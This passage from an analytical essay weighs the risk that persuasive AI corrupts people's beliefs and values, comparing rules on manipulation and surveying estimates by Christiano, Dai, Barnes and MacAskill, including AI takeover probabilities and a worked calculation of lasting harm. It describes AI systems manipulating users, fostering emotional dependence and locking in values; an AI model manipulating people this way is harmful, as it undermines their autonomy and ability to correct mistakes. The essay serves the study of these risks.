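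If 30% of such patients take the tablets after hearing the figures and 60% after hearing the story, the story leads another 300 out of every 1,000 to take them. This prevents about nine strokes, but the other 291 patients are frightened into taking tablets that make no difference to whether they have a stroke.

| Rule | Could the adviser tell the story? |
|---|---|
| Barnes's proposal to train for truthfulness | Yes, if the story doesn't mislead her about her own risk |
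| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not covered, since OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Not covered, since this isn't misuse on a severe scale |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably not, because it should help her make her own decision |
| Anthropic's constitution | Doubtful: the story is true and relevant, but the adviser chose it to exploit her fear |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, because the tablets are likely to help her |
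| China's draft rules | Unclear: the story may be emotional manipulation, but taking the tablets isn't unreasonable |

Now suppose she also takes a herbal remedy that reacts badly with the tablets, and she hasn't mentioned it. The adviser tells her the same story with the same good intentions, and she ends up in hospital. She has now suffered significant harm, so the EU ban's harm condition may no longer protect the adviser. The answer under the Model Spec and the constitution would be the same as before, because they apply to how the adviser influenced her.

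A rule about methods therefore prevents some manipulation but results in nine more strokes, while a rule about results requires someone to know what is good for the person being influenced. OpenAI is reluctant to take on that role. It explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

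The patient could settle part of this herself by telling the adviser in advance, "If I hesitate about a treatment that works, push me." She would then have chosen the method, and most people would see little wrong with the adviser using it. This works for tablets because she and her doctor can check later whether the tablets lowered her blood pressure. The man in the rent case could give his adviser the same permission on moral questions, but he would have no measurement he could use to check whether it had pushed him the wrong way.

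## Estimates of how much is at stake, 2021 to 2026

Several people have estimated the damage, some as the share of the future's value that people will lose and others as the probability of a certain kind of disaster. A 20% loss of value could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything or a certain loss of one fifth. All these figures are personal judgements, and most of the people who gave them said so.

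### How much value bad deliberation could cost

In 2021, Christiano proposed that people leave competition to their AIs. Dai asked him what fraction of all potential value he expected people to lose by failing to deliberate correctly. Dai was thinking of people who never recover from a bad idea, or who adopt one and then ask their AIs to lock it in. Dai's own answer was "easily >50%".

Christiano guessed that people would lose 10% of the future's value to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easy losses but few of the hard ones. On those figures, competition would save about 5% of the future's value, so giving it up would be worthwhile only if people gained more than that from being able to think without competitive pressure.

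He expected most of the easy losses to come from people's ability to lock in a poor view, rather than from poor thinking alone. He considered totalitarian states a small part of this risk, though discussions of lock-in often focus on them. He wasn't sure that a totalitarian society would do worse in this respect than a global democracy, since a majority can also make its mistakes permanent.

Dai inferred that Christiano was confident that almost everyone eventually abandons the bad ideas they get talked into, and asked what observation or mechanism supported this. Much of the gap between 20% and 50% therefore comes from different expectations about recovery. They agreed that the problem was neglected. Christiano rated it about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that people were investing 10 to 100 times less in it than in alignment.

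He also estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value, so a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth. If the extra time reduced the loss from bad deliberation by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save a thousand times as much value as the delay lost. But rivals would have to wait as well, and people alive now may not want to give up benefits they could have had in their lifetimes.

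### Barnes's three kinds of persuasive AI

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes thought that persuasion as a separate threat was maybe ten times smaller than alignment failure. But she also suggested that a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society. These estimates are compatible because the first excludes catastrophes that involve both. If alignment failure had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, persuasion would add about 2 percentage points by itself and play a significant part in about 5 of the 20.

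The first estimate may leave out much of what worried Dai. Barnes wrote that her analysis focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI. She thought the bigger risk might be that developers solve alignment in a narrow sense, but people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from damaging how they reflect.

She then gave probabilities for three kinds of persuasive AI. Each is the chance that someone could build the system at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning, with about $100 million of work beyond general progress in machine learning. Her example of long-horizon planning was an AI that could plan over months and do 90% of a chief executive's job. She called the probabilities "very made-up" and expected them to change with more thought.

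| Kind of AI | Her probability | What about half of people would do | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | 15% | Trust it above other sources for several days, despite a warning that it may lie and show fake videos | Little |
| Companion | 30% | Form an emotional bond within months, and let it affect their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | Some people form bonds, but nothing shows that half would |
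| Assistant | 30% | Prefer its advice to their friends' when they can't check the answer, let it filter their information, and become locked in to the product | Strong for reliance on advice, weak for the rest |

The highly competent persuader still looks far off. AI has shifted policy opinions by about 13 points in one conversation, but someone can change their mind about rent control without trusting the AI above everyone else. Participants in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments also accepted corrections of the AI's false claims, which we would expect them to resist if they trusted it above other sources.

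The companion scenario is harder to assess. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment, which is far below half. But most people don't use ChatGPT for companionship, whereas Barnes imagined a persona designed for one person, who could talk to it as much as they liked. A fair test would give such companions to randomly chosen people for several months, then compare the effect on their opinions with the effect of a new partner.

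The assistant is the closest to existing. Hundreds of millions of people use an AI assistant each week, and participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiments followed ChatGPT's moral advice almost as readily as a supposed expert's. There is less evidence that half of people would let an assistant filter most of their information, or would find it hard to switch to another. Barnes asked what somebody could build, not what companies sell, so this forecast looks likely to come true if the timing condition holds.

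That condition can't be checked yet, because an assistant that meets the definition in October 2026 counts only if AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning arrives in October 2027 or later. Even a clear success wouldn't show that 30% was too low, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

One reader thought Barnes's definitions were more extreme than anything likely within five years, and that the world could become dangerous without meeting them. In the reader's scenario for 2026, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda, but nobody falls in love with a chatbot. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to the propaganda estimate, since AI's immediate effect was almost twice that of professional canvassers. But the experiments tested single conversations, and the reader meant material that people see every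 week.

### Christiano's estimates in 2023

In 2023, Christiano estimated the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His total of 46% had three parts:

- **AI takeover, 22%.** This includes 15% for AI that people build and 7% for AI that those systems build later.
- **Other extinction, 9%.** Most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism made possible by rapid change.
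- **Other ways of ruining the future, 15%.** His examples were "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

The last part matters most here because it covers futures in which people survive and no AI seizes power. The first two parts leave 69% of cases, so Christiano's estimates imply that if humanity escaped both takeover and extinction, it would still have about a 22% chance (15 out of 69) of ruining its future within the decade. These estimates already assume that people try to prevent such outcomes.

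Persuasion is only part of that 15%. A government could create a permanent dystopia by force, and rivals could make unwise commitments out of fear of each other. Christiano didn't divide the figure further. If persuasion were the main cause in a third of these cases, that would be 5% of all futures and about 7% of those that escape takeover and extinction.

He warned readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only one of the estimates, the 15% chance of takeover by AI that people build, had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend that readers defer to that estimate, and recommended it even less for the others.

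His readers' estimates varied a lot. One put the total at 80% to 90%. Another gave similar figures for takeover but doubted that much else could cause a permanent catastrophe, arguing that the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

A third questioned the word "irreversibly". An immortal dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years and then lose power or have a change of heart. This would be terrible for everyone who lived under him, but humanity could still have a good future if it lasts for billions of years. Christiano's estimate should be lower if he counted only permanent mistakes than if he also counted those that last for centuries. The same ambiguity affects estimates of value corruption, since a society may eventually recover its better values, even if it takes a long time.

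### Estimates since 2025

Dai became more pessimistic about the time available. *Wei Dai's Shortform* discusses several AI risks that don't involve takeover, including persuasion, the concentration of power and the welfare of AIs. Dai thought that reducing all of them to an acceptable level would probably require a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Defence against manipulation might require solving metaphilosophy, and he judged from similar fields that this could take at least that long.

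That is a claim about whether at least one of several problems will remain unsolved, so it doesn't give a probability for persuasion alone. If there were three such problems, each with an independent 30% chance of remaining unsolved, the chance that at least one would remain unsolved would be about 66%. Someone could therefore agree with Dai and still expect people to solve the problem of persuasion. One reader doubted that a few decades would be enough, since people have worked on some of these problems for centuries.

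Forethought's researchers have estimated a much broader loss. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) multiplies the probability that humanity survives by how good the future is if it does. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines survival as avoiding, this century, a future of almost no value. MacAskill's example figures are an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of the best feasible value.

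Together these give 8% of the best possible outcome. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Keeping the same chance of survival but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

But the missing 90% includes every reason a surviving civilisation might fall short. For example, people might understand what is good but not care enough to do it, or they might continue a moral catastrophe that began long before AI. MacAskill's figures therefore don't measure how much of that loss AI persuasion would cause, and a 90% shortfall doesn't confirm Dai's estimate of over 50%.

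The benefit of fixing persuasion alone is also unclear. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that a future's value is the product of several factors. If there are five factors and each is at 63% of its best level, the future achieves about 10% of its potential value. Perfecting one factor raises that only to about 16%. If persuasion damages several factors at once, preventing that damage would achieve more.

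Some recent surveys cover related risks but don't measure human-AI safety problems specifically. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. But a future in which an AI corrupted people's values and left those people in charge might not count as disempowerment, however badly it turned out.

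The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked forecasters about more concrete outcomes that can be checked later, including financial losses from cybercrime and whether large economies would become authoritarian. A forecast about value corruption would be harder to score, because the judges would have to agree on what people would have valued without AI's influence, and AI might have influenced the judges too.

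Estimates that compare persuasion with alignment failure also depend on estimates of alignment failure, which keep changing. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If the risk from persuasion were always put at a tenth of that estimate, it would fall from about 4.5% to 0.65%, even though researchers' optimism about alignment doesn't make people harder to mislead.

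Better alignment could make this problem more likely, because more futures would reach the point where it matters. If Christiano's 22% for takeover fell to 5% and everything else stayed the same, 86% of futures would escape takeover and extinction instead of 69%. If people still ruined the same proportion of those futures (15 in 69), the probability of ruining the future in some other way would rise from 15% to about 19%.

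### Reasons for a high estimate

One reason is that things could go wrong in many ways. Dai described four in 2018, including irresistible temptations and persuasive bad arguments. If each had an independent 15% chance of doing lasting damage, the chance that at least one would do so would be 48%. But the four may not be independent, since the same safeguards might prevent them all or the same weakness might allow them all. If either all four did lasting damage or none did, the chance would be only 15%.

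The known defences are also weakest on moral questions, where the stakes are highest, because accuracy rules and message filters do little to settle them. The tendency of persuasive effects to fade is limited comfort too. Barnes pointed out that a persuader doesn't need to change anyone permanently in one conversation if people trust it as a source of advice and come back before the effect wears off.

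Neglect could raise the risk too. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that a problem is unlikely to be solved in deployed AI while decision-makers don't understand it. Solving the problems they do understand may even leave less time for the others, because companies can then deploy AI sooner. Dai includes human-AI safety in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of problems he has tried to make easier to recognise.

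But the neglect of these problems is a stronger reason to work on them than to expect the worst. Easy solutions may still be available when few people have worked on a problem, and attention can increase quickly after a visible failure. OpenAI, for example, began using a measure of sycophancy as a training signal within months of the GPT-4o update. Most participants in the 2026 survey also wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and there was broad agreement in the memos they shared that risks from aligned AI deserved much more attention.

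Lock-in could make these harms permanent. When a society adopts a foolish belief today, the next generation can still question it. People could use AI that teaches children, drafts laws and enforces agreements to prevent that questioning, perhaps believing that they were protecting the truth. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a pessimistic scenario in which people eagerly use AI to fix beliefs in place "to prevent misinformation".

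### Reasons for a low estimate

Sceptics start from the idea that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, a view associated with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Barnes accepted a version of this idea and gave several examples. MKUltra, a secret American programme, tried to develop extreme methods of manipulation without much success, though she had the impression that it was badly run. People have long been able to fake photographs, and this hasn't caused much harm. Studies that found measurable effects from propaganda and misinformation mostly found small ones, such as 1 or 2 percentage points of the vote, though people were often exposed for only minutes a week.

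This is good evidence against a future in which one short video takes over people's minds. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because wariness protects people mainly from sources they have no reason to trust. Suppose an assistant has correctly answered a woman's questions about her tax return, her boiler and her train times for five years. She reasonably trusts it, because she has tested those answers by acting on them. If she then asks whether she should forgive her father, she will trust its answer in the same way, although its record is very little evidence of how well it can advise her on that.

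Barnes thought that most past alarms about public reasoning had been mistaken, and that worries about persuasion were especially likely to be exaggerated while social media was such a heated political subject. She therefore wanted stronger evidence than usual before treating persuasion as a major threat.

This record is more reassuring about false beliefs than about values. If people had feared that television would make everyone believe the Earth was flat, we could see that it didn't. But if a new medium had made people care less about their neighbours, later generations might think the alarm had been foolish, partly because they shared the new attitude. This doesn't mean the old alarms were right, but it makes them hard to judge.

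Later AI systems may also help. One reader of Christiano's 2023 estimates noted that people might face these dangers only after they had an enormous amount of superhuman AI labour. They could use it to develop better tests for manipulation, better philosophy and ways to undo damage. That could justify concentrating on preventing takeover now and leaving persuasion to more capable researchers.

The plan could fail if AI becomes good at persuasion several years before it becomes good at philosophy, because people's values may already have changed by the time AI can help. People would also have to want that help, and the man who stopped paying his brother's rent won't ask an AI to repair his values if he thinks they have improved.

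The most general reason for optimism is that people and societies can recover from their mistakes. People leave cults, governments repeal bad laws, and children reject what their parents taught them. On this view, AI may mislead millions of people and do great damage for a time without much effect on the long-run future. Dai replies that past recoveries happened when rivals could overtake a society that reasoned badly and nobody could make a belief permanent.

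### Putting the arguments into numbers

A rough calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step. The two sets of inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Step | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide exposure:** most people rely on AI when they form views about what matters | 0.9 | 0.9 |
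| **Net harm:** this makes their values worse overall, even counting the good it does | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Failure to correct:** the damage is still there when it becomes practically permanent | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of lasting harm** | 5.4% | 27% |

The two estimates differ fivefold, though both sets of inputs look reasonable. Exposure accounts for none of the difference, and it is the easiest input to estimate because so many people already use chatbots. Even if exposure were really 0.7, the higher estimate would fall only to 21%.

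The existing evidence on net harm is mixed. Chatbots have made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel, but have also talked people out of conspiracy theories. Most of these studies measured beliefs or intentions after a single session. To estimate net harm properly, researchers would need to know how years of advice change people's values, and which of those changes people would endorse on reflection.

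Researchers have the least evidence about whether societies would fail to correct these problems. Persuasion experiments have followed people for months, but lock-in, in which AI makes a society's values permanent, could take decades. Nobody has observed lock-in, so researchers can't count how often societies recover before it happens.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes for lock-in to become possible. Suppose a society has a 20% chance each decade of correcting a bad change in its values. The change would remain in 51% of cases after 30 years, close to the higher input, and in 21% after 70 years, close to the lower one. If lock-in became possible after only ten years, the change would remain in 80%, and the higher case would rise from 27% to 43%.

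The chance of correction matters just as much. If each bad change had a 50% chance of being corrected every decade, fewer than 1% would survive 70 years, and the risk would almost disappear. There are historical examples of both quick and slow corrections, but we can't infer from them how often people would correct a change that their own advisers kept telling them was right.

The inputs may also depend on one another. If AI badly damages people's values, they may become less interested in reconsidering them, which makes correction less likely. Someone who thinks the lower and higher cases are equally likely should therefore average the two results, which gives about 16%, rather than average each input and then multiply, which gives 14%.

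These results are probabilities of lasting harm, whereas Dai and Christiano estimated lost value. Comparing them requires a fourth number, the share of the future's value lost when the harm occurs. If that share averages half, the expected losses are about 3% and 14%. For an expected loss of 50% with exposure at 0.9, the other three numbers would each have to be about 0.82. Dai's estimate therefore requires high values for all four numbers, or large losses from other kinds of bad deliberation, which he did include.

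The calculation also leaves out some routes to disaster. An AI that misleads a handful of rulers could do lasting harm even if most people never rely on it. People might also avoid lock-in but do something irreversible in the meantime, such as starting a war.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them and recommends that analysts also use tools other than probabilities. Instead of guessing the third input, failure to correct, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. For lasting harm to be as likely as AI takeover, which Christiano puts at 22%, failure to correct would have to reach 0.41 if net harm is 0.6, or 0.81 if net harm is 0.3. Someone choosing between work on takeover and work on persuasion can start by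 asking whether people would correct such damage more than half the time.
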